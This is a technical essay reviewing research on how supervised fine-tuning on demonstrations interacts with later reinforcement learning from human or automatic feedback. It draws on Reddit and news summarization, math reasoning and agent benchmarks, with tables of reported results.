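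In the other experiment, *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024), reinforcement learning produced cleaner summaries with higher automatic scores than likelihood training. Light editing of the supervised model's outputs closed the gap, so in this case reinforcement learning had mainly corrected the form of the summaries.

### What reinforcement learning added to Reddit summaries

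The main evidence against this view comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose models trained on human feedback did much better than their supervised ones. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got the top score of 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. It was ahead on every scale, most of all on coverage.

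Some of this advantage came from length. The feedback models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can cover more. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. At equal lengths, labelers would still have preferred the feedback model to the references about 65% of the time.

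The gains carried over to news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarize. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7, and the supervised model averaged 4.41. The base model scored 4.60 with news examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning on the Reddit demonstrations helped less on news than a good prompt did. A model fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.40, only slightly more than the feedback model, and its summaries were much longer.

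These differences are too large to call a minor refinement, but a defender of demonstrations can reply that the experiment compared cheap data with expensive data as much as it compared two methods. The demonstrations were casual summaries by Reddit users, while the comparisons took trained labelers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this in Appendix D of their paper. A fair test would have used a similar amount of labeler time to write high-quality demonstrations, which they did not do because it was too expensive.

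### Better summaries to imitate

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ran part of the missing test in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They hired experienced annotators to write 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts, which evaluators preferred to the original Reddit summaries 72% of the time. They then fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on the annotators' summaries.

Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the annotators' only 28.9% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to the 61% above, because the annotators' summaries were much harder to beat. The model also chose its tokens partly at random, which tends to lower quality.

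The same annotators had compared two model-written summaries of each post, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on those choices. They used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an instruction-tuned GPT-3. The chosen summaries beat those from every model they had only fine-tuned, including the one trained on the annotators' summaries. This result is evidence that comparisons are valuable, but it is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because the reward model only selected among finished summaries and the two methods used different GPT-3 models.

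The best result came from combining the two kinds of data. An instruction-tuned model revised its own summaries in response to written criticism, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions. The fine-tuned model alone won 31.3% of comparisons with the annotators' summaries. When the reward model picked the best of 64 samples from it, the figure rose to 50.8%.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers is more favorable to small datasets. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model fine-tuned on revisions based on 100 pieces of criticism matched the original Reddit summaries, winning 51% of comparisons. The researchers wrote that criticism themselves. The later study used 100 pieces from hired annotators, which were more varied, and got weaker results.

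### Demonstrations and comparisons per hour

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* comes closest to testing the two methods with equal labeling effort. OpenAI researchers had the same trained labelers write demonstrations and make comparisons for a six-billion-parameter model that summarized passages from the early parts of books. They trained supervised models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the models trained on 5,000 and 10,000, they collected about as many comparisons as it had demonstrations, then ran one round of reinforcement learning.

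A comparison took about a third as long as a demonstration. Counting each comparison as one unit of time and each demonstration as three gives these totals:

| Supervised only | Time | With reinforcement learning | Time | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 30,000 | 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 20,000 | About equal |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 60,000 | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 40,000 | Reinforcement learning |

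After the first 10,000 demonstrations, adding 10,000 comparisons improved the model more than adding another 10,000 demonstrations did, and took a third of the labeling time. At this scale, then, good demonstrations do not fully replace comparisons. But comparisons had this advantage only once the model had reached a certain quality. By then, supervised fine-tuning had already produced much of the improvement, and every reinforcement learning run started from a supervised model.

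The calculation covers only people's time. Reinforcement learning also needs much more computing, so demonstrations might still be cheaper for a small project. The test also used far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples, and adding demonstrations was already helping less and less over that range, which fits the claim that quantity soon stops helping.

### Why imitation stays near the average

A model that imitates its examples perfectly repeats their faults as often as they occur, so its summaries are no better on average than the examples. The Reddit scores fit this well, since 23% of the references and 20% of the supervised model's summaries got top marks. Improving or filtering the examples, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a reliable way to raise the average quality of an imitator's output.

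Comparisons can reward a combination of details that no example contains. Suppose some summaries of a post about a first date mention the trip to the beach, others mention the writer's nerves, and none mentions both. Labelers prefer either kind to a summary with neither. A reward model that gives one point for each detail will give two points to a summary with both, although no labeler has seen one. If the policy includes each detail 30% of the time, independently, 9% of its samples will include both. Imitation training does not reward raising that share, whereas reinforcement learning can make such summaries the most common kind.

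How much there is to gain depends on how much the policy's outputs vary. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. Its average reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)$$

At $\lambda=0$ the policy is the starting model. If better demonstrations halve the standard deviation of its rewards, the variance and the initial gain from reinforcement learning both fall to a quarter. So uniformly good demonstrations leave less for reinforcement learning to improve, as defenders of demonstrations expect, unless all the examples share a weakness.

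The Reddit reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version less than two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for human judges. A policy trained on their scores will learn to write longer summaries than people want.

A separate reward model contains no information beyond the labelers' choices, so it may still seem odd that it helps at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Reddit posts in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained a supervised model directly on the comparisons using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred summaries relative to rejected ones. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest-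 and lowest-ranked summaries.

The second method did better, even with the same starting model and number of training steps. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons is more useful for training a reward model than for training the policy directly. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size. Demonstrations train the policy directly on writing, the harder skill, which may be why their returns diminish sooner.

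## The case that supervised fine-tuning can hold reinforcement learning back

Experiments by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, suggest that the fine-tuned model with the best score can be a poor starting policy for reinforcement learning. Good demonstrations raise a model's score, and they say it is common practice in industry to fine-tune until the score stops rising, then begin reinforcement learning from the best version. They add that separate teams often run the two stages, each with its own targets.

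### How a better score can hide a worse start

Two hypothetical models attempt the same 100 math problems. Model A solves each of 50 problems 80% of the time and never solves the other 50. Model B solves each of 90 problems 25% of the time and never solves the other 10.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Model B | 22.5% | 90% | 85.5% |

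The last column assumes that reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95% on every problem the model sometimes solves, and teaches it nothing about the others. Model A is better for someone who needs one answer now, but model B is the better starting policy because with 16 samples per problem it would find a correct answer to almost all of its 90 problems.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model like B more like A. If the demonstrations always solve a type of problem the same way, training lowers the loss by shifting probability toward that method and away from others. Where that method fails, the model has fewer alternatives to try.

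Supervised fine-tuning can also overwrite abilities the model already had. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on demonstrations that used a Python tool. Its accuracy without the tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1% on a hard math benchmark, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. The model was writing programs as text, making up their output, and trying again. Mixing in demonstrations without the tool brought accuracy back to 49.0%.

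The supervised loss makes such damage likely. A network computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a demonstrated token has probability $p$, the loss pushes up its score in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is 0.99 for a token at 1% but 0.10 for a token at 90%. Training therefore changes the model most where it gives demonstrated tokens low probability. The model needs some of these changes, but others copy flaws in the examples, such as the missing key points in many reference summaries.

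### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on worked math solutions, then ran GRPO from the resulting checkpoints. They scored the models by pass@1 averaged over seven math benchmarks. Each reinforcement learning run took up to five days. They did at least four runs for each recipe and reported the best result.

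Their *dataset-level* design drew all examples from one source and varied the number of examples, the number of epochs and the learning rate. Training for eight epochs instead of two on the same examples produced a better supervised model, but a noticeably worse one after reinforcement learning. Mistral's supervised score kept rising for up to four epochs, while its score after reinforcement learning leveled off after two. In one comparison on MATH problems, a Llama model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower than one trained on repeated examples before reinforcement learning, but 5.94 points higher afterward.

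A little repetition still helped. With the same computing budget, training for two epochs on half the examples usually gave better results than training for one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The *instance-level* design kept the training procedure fixed and varied the examples, using the shortest solutions, the longest, a random selection, or a mixture. The shortest solutions raised the supervised score fastest, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but they led to significantly lower final scores than random ones did.

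In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning substantially raised Qwen3's score whichever set of examples was used. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, only the longest solutions, and an equal mixture of the longest and shortest, raised the score after reinforcement learning. The other sets lowered it. This fits the suspicion that Qwen's pretraining already includes demonstrations.

Kang and colleagues report correlations and individual cases, but not how often a model with a higher supervised score ended up with a lower final score. The first number in each cell below is the *rank correlation* with the final score, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order. The second is $R^2$, the share of the variation in final scores that a straight-line prediction explains. *Held-out loss* is the supervised loss on examples the model did not train on.

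| Design | Model | Supervised pass@1 | Held-out loss | Supervised pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-level | Llama | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| Dataset-level | Mistral | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Instance-level | Llama | 0.69 / 0.58 | – | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Instance-level | Mistral | 0.70 / 0.73 | – | 0.98 / 0.98 |

If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, their rank correlation gives a rough failure rate. The model with the higher supervised pass@1 would end up behind after reinforcement learning in about 21 to 25% of pairs, and the model with the higher supervised pass@64 would in about 6 to 12%. Supervised pass@1 is therefore a useful but unreliable guide, and pass@64 is considerably better.

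Held-out loss did best at predicting Mistral's final scores in the dataset-level design, where it raised $R^2$ by 0.50. Held-out loss rises when a model starts to memorize its examples, and the models with the highest held-out loss gained least from reinforcement learning. Researchers cannot use it to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others.

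Each row of the table covers only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, so the exact figures are uncertain. LIMA's responses kept improving while its held-out loss got worse, but that doesn't contradict this result, since LIMA had no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

### Whether reinforcement learning can restore what is lost

Narrowing would matter less if reinforcement learning regularly found answers outside the starting policy's range. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. Their mathematics experiments started from base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

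The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in one benchmark than its trained version did. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

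Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

If reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability among answers the starting policy can already produce, it may not recover answers that a supervised stage removed. But these math runs had no supervised stage, so reinforcement learning can narrow a model by itself. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that direct reinforcement learning raised pass@32.

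Supervised fine-tuning can even widen the range. Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned version beat the base model however many attempts each was given. Demonstrations can therefore add methods a model lacks, as well as crowd out ones it has.

Later studies found that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its starting policy. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images solved none of the two-turn mazes, even in 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of them.

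*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual math problems during training. The model became able to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but it lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it.

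This need not contradict the earlier point, also made in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), that the policy learns nothing from a problem with no correct sample. A model that fails eight times may still succeed on a later attempt.

According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), early training can narrow a model's range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. So a narrow start need not limit a model permanently, but overcoming it may take longer training or carefully chosen problems.

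### Giving some tokens less weight

Some researchers have tried to limit the damage by changing the supervised update. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, give each demonstrated token a weight $m_t$:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets every weight to 1. An earlier method, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), sets each token's weight to the probability that the model currently gives it. This creates a feedback loop in which tokens that are already probable get larger weights, which makes them more probable and raises their weights further. Improbable tokens get less and less training.

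PriFT breaks the loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model, made before fine-tuning. One version, PriFT-prob, weights each token by its probability under the frozen model. The other, PriFT-mass, either keeps a token or ignores it. It adds the demonstrated token's probability to those of all other tokens that are no more likely under the frozen model, and keeps the token if the total is at least 0.5. Suppose the frozen model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Their totals are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.25, so PriFT-mass would train on either of the first two but ignore the third.

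Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 math solutions and then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Before fine-tuning, the model's average accuracy over 16 attempts (*Avg@16*), which estimates pass@1, was 29.87, and its pass@16 was 66.40.

| Supervised method | Avg@16 before RL | Avg@16 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.22 | 42.67 | 55.03 | 70.24 |
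| DFT | 36.36 | 39.63 | 57.41 | 59.40 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.65 | 46.23 | 63.77 | 70.16 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.21 | 47.65 | 65.58 | 67.58 |

After reinforcement learning, PriFT-mass was 4.98 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning on Avg@16. Ordinary fine-tuning was the better of the two existing methods that Wang and colleagues took through reinforcement learning. DFT shows most clearly that a model's score after supervised fine-tuning can mislead. It led ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points before reinforcement learning but trailed it by 3 afterward. On a smaller Qwen model, however, DFT still led by 3 points after reinforcement learning.

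PriFT did less well on pass@16, where ordinary fine-tuning finished level with PriFT-prob and ahead of PriFT-mass. Wang and colleagues also don't report running reinforcement learning directly on the original base model, so the experiment compares ways of doing the supervised stage but doesn't show that the stage is worthwhile.

PriFT could have a serious drawback for summaries. A token can be improbable because it is a quirk of the writer or because the model is wrong about something important, and PriFT would give it little or no weight in either case. In the earlier invented example, the model gave the correct price a probability of only 10%. If each price is one token, PriFT-prob would give the correct price a weight of 0.1, and PriFT-mass would give it no weight.

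### Protecting the strongest directions

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects parts of the network instead of reweighting tokens. A model's parameters are mostly arranged in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. Let $W_0$ be a matrix before fine-tuning, $W$ the same matrix during fine-tuning, and $U_k$ and $V_k$ the $k$ strongest output and input directions of $W_0$. The method adds this penalty to the supervised loss for each selected matrix:

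$$\lambda\,\big\|U_k^{\top}(W-W_0)V_k\big\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared changes in how the strongest input directions map to the strongest output directions. It does not restrict the rest of the matrix. The main experiments used 768 directions and $\lambda=1$.

The reasoning is that the strongest directions support many general abilities, so changing them is likely to do damage. In the matrices the researchers examined, the strongest 5% of directions accounted for about 20% of a standard measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes.

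They tested the method on three instruction-tuned models, which they fine-tuned on math solutions and then trained with DAPO. The table shows how many percentage points higher average accuracy was with the method than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Math, before RL | Math, after RL | Other tasks, before RL | Other tasks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
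| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The advantage remained after reinforcement learning in every case and often grew, and the supervised stage took only 6% more GPU time. But most of the differences are small, and on the 3B model another method had a slightly higher math pass@k average.

Other methods repair a model that is already over-trained. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called Rejuvenation, which blends the model with its base model and resets selected neurons.

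### When more fitting helps

The case against a long supervised stage has an important exception. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of biographies so that a model could not have learned the facts in pretraining. Some questions required the model to recall facts from training, others required it to read new facts in the prompt, and harder ones required both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The model might read who the editor is in the prompt, then recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

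The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on the two skills separately and saved four checkpoints. They then ran reinforcement learning from each checkpoint on the combined questions.

| Supervised steps | Training loss | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor on all types of question |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | About the best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | No further gain and no loss |

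Stopping early would have been a mistake here, and near-perfect memorization did no harm. The last checkpoint's outputs also varied much less than those of the one before it, so low variety alone does not make a model a bad starting point for reinforcement learning.

The content of the examples mattered more. Models fine-tuned on a small sample of the combined questions had similar scores before reinforcement learning but gained almost nothing from it. Another comparison used questions about relationships that no training question had used. After reinforcement learning, models that had first learned the separate skills averaged 48.8% on them, compared with 31.5% for models that had first trained on combined questions.

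When reinforcement learning came after supervised training on the separate skills, it also kept its lead over the supervised model at 512 attempts, so it had probably taught the model something new. The lead disappeared by 32 attempts when the supervised training had used the combined questions.

These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues. In the biography experiment, a high loss meant the model had not yet learned facts and skills it would need. In the math experiments, the models could already do much of the task, and repetition increasingly taught them the details of particular solutions. Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested only four checkpoints of one small model, so their results do not show that heavy fitting is safe in general.

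### Choosing a checkpoint

A good final model puts most of its probability on one good answer. A good starting policy has the skills the task requires, gives some probability to good answers on as many prompts as possible, and remains stable during further training.

In the tool-use study, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from three checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning. After 1 epoch, the model called the tool often but had not learned to use it well. After 16, it had a higher pass@1 than after 8, but had begun to copy the quirks of the model that wrote its demonstrations. Reinforcement learning succeeded only from the 8-epoch checkpoint and eventually collapsed from the other two. The researchers recommend choosing a checkpoint by its pass@k and the length of its answers.

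The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which training for several epochs helps when supervised fine-tuning is the last stage, but earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

Careful checkpoint selection may matter less for a final model. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that choosing checkpoints by their generated answers beat choosing the one with the lowest held-out loss by 0.71 to 0.85 points, but could not establish that it beat keeping the last checkpoint.

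A team planning reinforcement learning could save several checkpoints and treat the original model as another candidate. Following Kang and colleagues, it would first discard any candidate that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then rank the rest by pass@64. Sampling 64 answers to each of 500 problems produces 32,000 answers per checkpoint, about 0.6% of the number R1-Zero generated during training.

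If the team has the resources, it should then run reinforcement learning from the best few candidates. These runs need to be long enough to show which checkpoint finishes highest, because it may not be the one that improves fastest at first.

Pass@64 is not available for summaries. The nearest substitute is to sample many summaries of each post and have people rate a typical one and the best few. If two checkpoints write equally good typical summaries, the one whose best summaries are rated higher is probably the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

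## Does the starting model still show in the final summaries?

If supervised fine-tuning only gives reinforcement learning a head start, a policy that starts as a base model should eventually write much the same summaries as one that starts as a supervised model. If the starting model instead determines which summaries the policy finds, the two policies' summaries should still differ at the end of training.

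OpenAI researchers trained both kinds of policy a year before Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 base model to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/DM news articles.

### GPT-2 from two starts

For the base start, the researchers gave GPT-2 a post or article followed by "TL;DR:" and let it write up to 75 tokens, with no example summaries. They cut each summary off at a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, and showed labelers only summaries that had such a break. During reinforcement learning, a summary without one got a fixed score of −1. This rule taught the model when to stop, which is one of the things a model usually learns from demonstrations.

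The other policy first made one pass through the human summaries in the dataset, then went through reinforcement learning.

Labelers picked the best of four summaries, $y_0$ to $y_3$. If $y_b$ is the one they picked, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With two summaries instead of four, this becomes the pairwise loss from the later Reddit work. Each main run used 60,000 human labels and two million sampled summaries. As training went on, labelers judged the current policy's summaries and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

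The supervised stage therefore probably changed more than the policy's starting point. The two policies gave labelers different summaries to judge, so they would have ended up with different reward models as well. The experiment compares two whole procedures, and these are the results:

| Measure | Base model | Supervised only | RL from base | RL from supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied, Reddit | – | – | 71% | 6% |
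| Whole sentences copied, news | – | – | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit | 6 | 8 | 26 | 11 |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, news | 6 | 19 | 29 | 20 |
| Average ROUGE, Reddit | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Average ROUGE, news | 20.6 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Labelers' choice between the two RL policies, Reddit | – | – | 80% | 20% |
| Labelers' choice between the two RL policies, news | – | – | 74% | 26% |

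The starting model still clearly showed in the summaries after two million samples. For a news article about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the policy that started from the base model wrote two long sentences in the style of a news report, about an overnight stop that had stretched to two and a half weeks. The policy that started from the supervised model wrote four short sentences, much like the bullet-point highlights in its demonstrations, and added that the plane had left Abu Dhabi on March 9.

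### Why the measures disagree

The supervised start did better on ROUGE, and the base start did better on accuracy and with labelers. Each measure favors something different.

Starting from a supervised model gives an advantage on ROUGE because the model was trained on human summaries like the ones ROUGE compares its output with. A higher score may only mean that the model has learned the style of those summaries. In the later project, the feedback models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models on Reddit posts, but labelers much preferred the feedback models' summaries.

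Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted whole from an article usually stays true. The policy that started from the supervised model paraphrased, often badly according to Ziegler and colleagues, swapping names or combining sentences in ways that made them false. The researchers judged accuracy themselves. With only 30 summaries per model, the gap between 26 and 11 is too large to be chance, but the gaps between 8 and 11 and between 19 and 20 could be. The results therefore don't clearly show that reinforcement learning made the supervised model more accurate, even though labelers were instructed to penalize false statements.

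The labelers' preferences are the hardest to interpret. Their instructions did not tell them to penalize copying, and they could quickly confirm that a summary was true by checking whether it was copied from the source. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They also slightly preferred those three sentences to the output of the policy trained from the base model. When the researchers did the same task, they agreed with one another on which of four summaries was best about 60% of the time, but with the labelers less than half the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time.

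Results from the later project suggest that this preference for copying was a mistake on Reddit but partly justified on news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, and simple extracts from Reddit posts did poorly in their evaluations. Their larger reward model ranked the human summary above the post's first three sentences 56% of the time. On news, however, their labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for human summaries. The researchers checked these ratings and generally agreed with them.

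Poor human summaries probably account for some of the 97%. The later project used only carefully filtered posts, but the 2019 project did not. One user wrote a long post about the singer Emma Blackery and summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Almost any coherent sentence from the post would be a better summary. Supervised training on such data is also a weak test of how much good demonstrations could help.

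Each preference figure comes from 1,024 comparisons, with three labelers voting on each, so sampling error is under two percentage points. Differences between training runs are a bigger source of noise. On Reddit, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, even though more labels would not be expected to make a policy worse. Variation that large could not easily produce an 80% or 74% preference, or the huge difference in copying, but it could produce the difference in ROUGE. On news, the two starting models led to ROUGE scores 2.9 points apart, and the researchers warned that a similar gap between two ways of collecting labels might be largely noise.

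### How a difference survives training

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the copying began by accident. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any fine-tuning, and those summaries were accurate, so reinforcement learning made copying more common. The supervised model had learned from people who mostly used their own words, so it presumably had less copying to reinforce.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how such a difference can last. For any two summaries $a$ and $b$ of the same post, it implies

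$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\pi^{*}(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the two summaries have the same reward, the last factor is 1, and the final policy keeps the starting model's ratio between them, even after unlimited training. If one has a higher reward, the ratio shifts in its favor, but the shift begins from the starting model's ratio.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a base model copies in 20% of its summaries and a supervised model in 1%, and that reinforcement learning multiplies each model's odds of copying by 36. The base model would then copy in 90% of its summaries and the supervised model in about 27%. Although training changed both models' odds by the same factor, someone reading the final summaries would think it had taught the base model to copy and the supervised model not to.

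In the 2019 experiment, the labelers' choices favored copying, so the policy from the supervised start could have gotten a higher reward by copying more. It may not have trained long enough to learn this. In a separate test, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive text, using an artificial reward for which they could estimate the best possible policy. After two million samples, the number used in their main runs, GPT-2 was still well short of that optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. With longer training, the summarization policy from the supervised start might also have come to rely on copying.

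Defenders and critics of the supervised stage can both use this result. The supervised stage kept the policy from just copying sentences from the source, which matters to anyone who wants a summary in new words. But copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the policy's paraphrases of Reddit posts were usually false.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether base-model samples are good enough for training a reward model. In one version, labelers compared only summaries from the original GPT-2, and the researchers trained the reward model once on their choices. On both datasets, labelers preferred the policy trained with continually updated comparisons about two thirds of the time. On Reddit, the policy trained with the fixed reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. This supports the argument that a reward model learns less from weak samples. But the better policy also started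 from the base model, and its comparisons improved because the policy itself improved, without any demonstrations.

### A supervised start in every run

Stiennon and colleagues started all six of their PPO policies from a supervised model. Labelers' strong preference for the feedback models therefore shows what reinforcement learning can add to supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test whether reinforcement learning needs a supervised start.

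The paper contains some evidence on how much of the starting model remains. The table below covers summaries of news articles, which none of these models had been trained to write. The base models had examples of news summaries in their prompts, and the others had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts. The last column is the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appear, in the same order, in the article.

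| Model | Overall quality (1–7) | Average length in characters | Word pairs shared with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.3B | 4.11 | 141 | 76.3% |
| Supervised, 1.3B | 4.26 | 138 | 59.5% |
| After RL, 1.3B | 4.86 | 166 | 64.8% |
| Base, 6.7B | 4.60 | 142 | 76.2% |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 4.41 | 127 | 56.9% |
| After RL, 6.7B | 5.25 | 175 | 51.2% |

Training on Reddit summaries raised the smaller model's score on news and lowered the larger one's. Length explains only part of the larger model's drop. Its score rises by about 0.38 points for every 100 extra characters, so being 15 characters shorter than the base model would account for about 0.06 of the 0.19-point drop. Reinforcement learning then added 0.84 points, so a starting model that scores lower than a well-prompted base model can still lead to a much better policy. Nobody ran reinforcement learning from the prompted base model,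 so we don't know whether it would have ended higher or lower.

The models copied almost as much after reinforcement learning as they had after supervised fine-tuning. The larger model's copying fell from 56.9% to 51.2%, compared with 76.2% for the base model. On Reddit posts, copying fell from 48.9% to 46.0%, compared with 61.4% for the base model.

This looks consistent with the 2019 result, since a supervised start again led to a policy that paraphrases. But the labelers had changed too. If the new reward model gave no extra reward for copying, a policy trained from the base model might also have copied less. The later project also used larger models and collected its labels in batches, so comparing the two projects can't separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of better labels.

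*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) came closer to a general test. It compared reinforcement learning with and without a supervised stage on seven language tasks, including CNN/DM summaries, using automatic scores as rewards. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward could improve a model more than supervised training on five times as much data, but combining the two worked best. A model with 220 million parameters trained with both outperformed a supervised model with 3 billion.

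Runs without a separate supervised stage need careful interpretation here, because the software trains models such as GPT-2 and T5. Google's original T5 models were trained on supervised tasks during pretraining, including news summarization, so a policy that starts from one of them has already seen demonstrations. The KL penalty in these experiments also used the initial model as its reference, so changing the initial model also changed the reference.

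### Agents trained with one recipe

Researchers have run better-controlled comparisons on agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO with the same settings and number of steps to policies with different starting points in three environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as putting two books on a bed, in a simulated home described in text. In WebShop, it buys a product that fits a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions that take several searches.

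Only one of the two sets of policies first imitated demonstrations of the task. The paper calls the other set's starting point the raw pretrained model, but these models were instruction-tuned, so they had already had general training. The experiment tests whether an agent needs demonstrations of the particular task. The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where they measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

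| Task | Model | No demonstrations, before RL | No demonstrations, after RL | Demonstrations, before RL | Demonstrations, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama 3B | 8.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 92.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | 14.8 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 91.4 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 8B | 25.0 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 93.8 |
| WebShop | Llama 3B | 0.0 | 3.9 | 41.8 | 82.0 |
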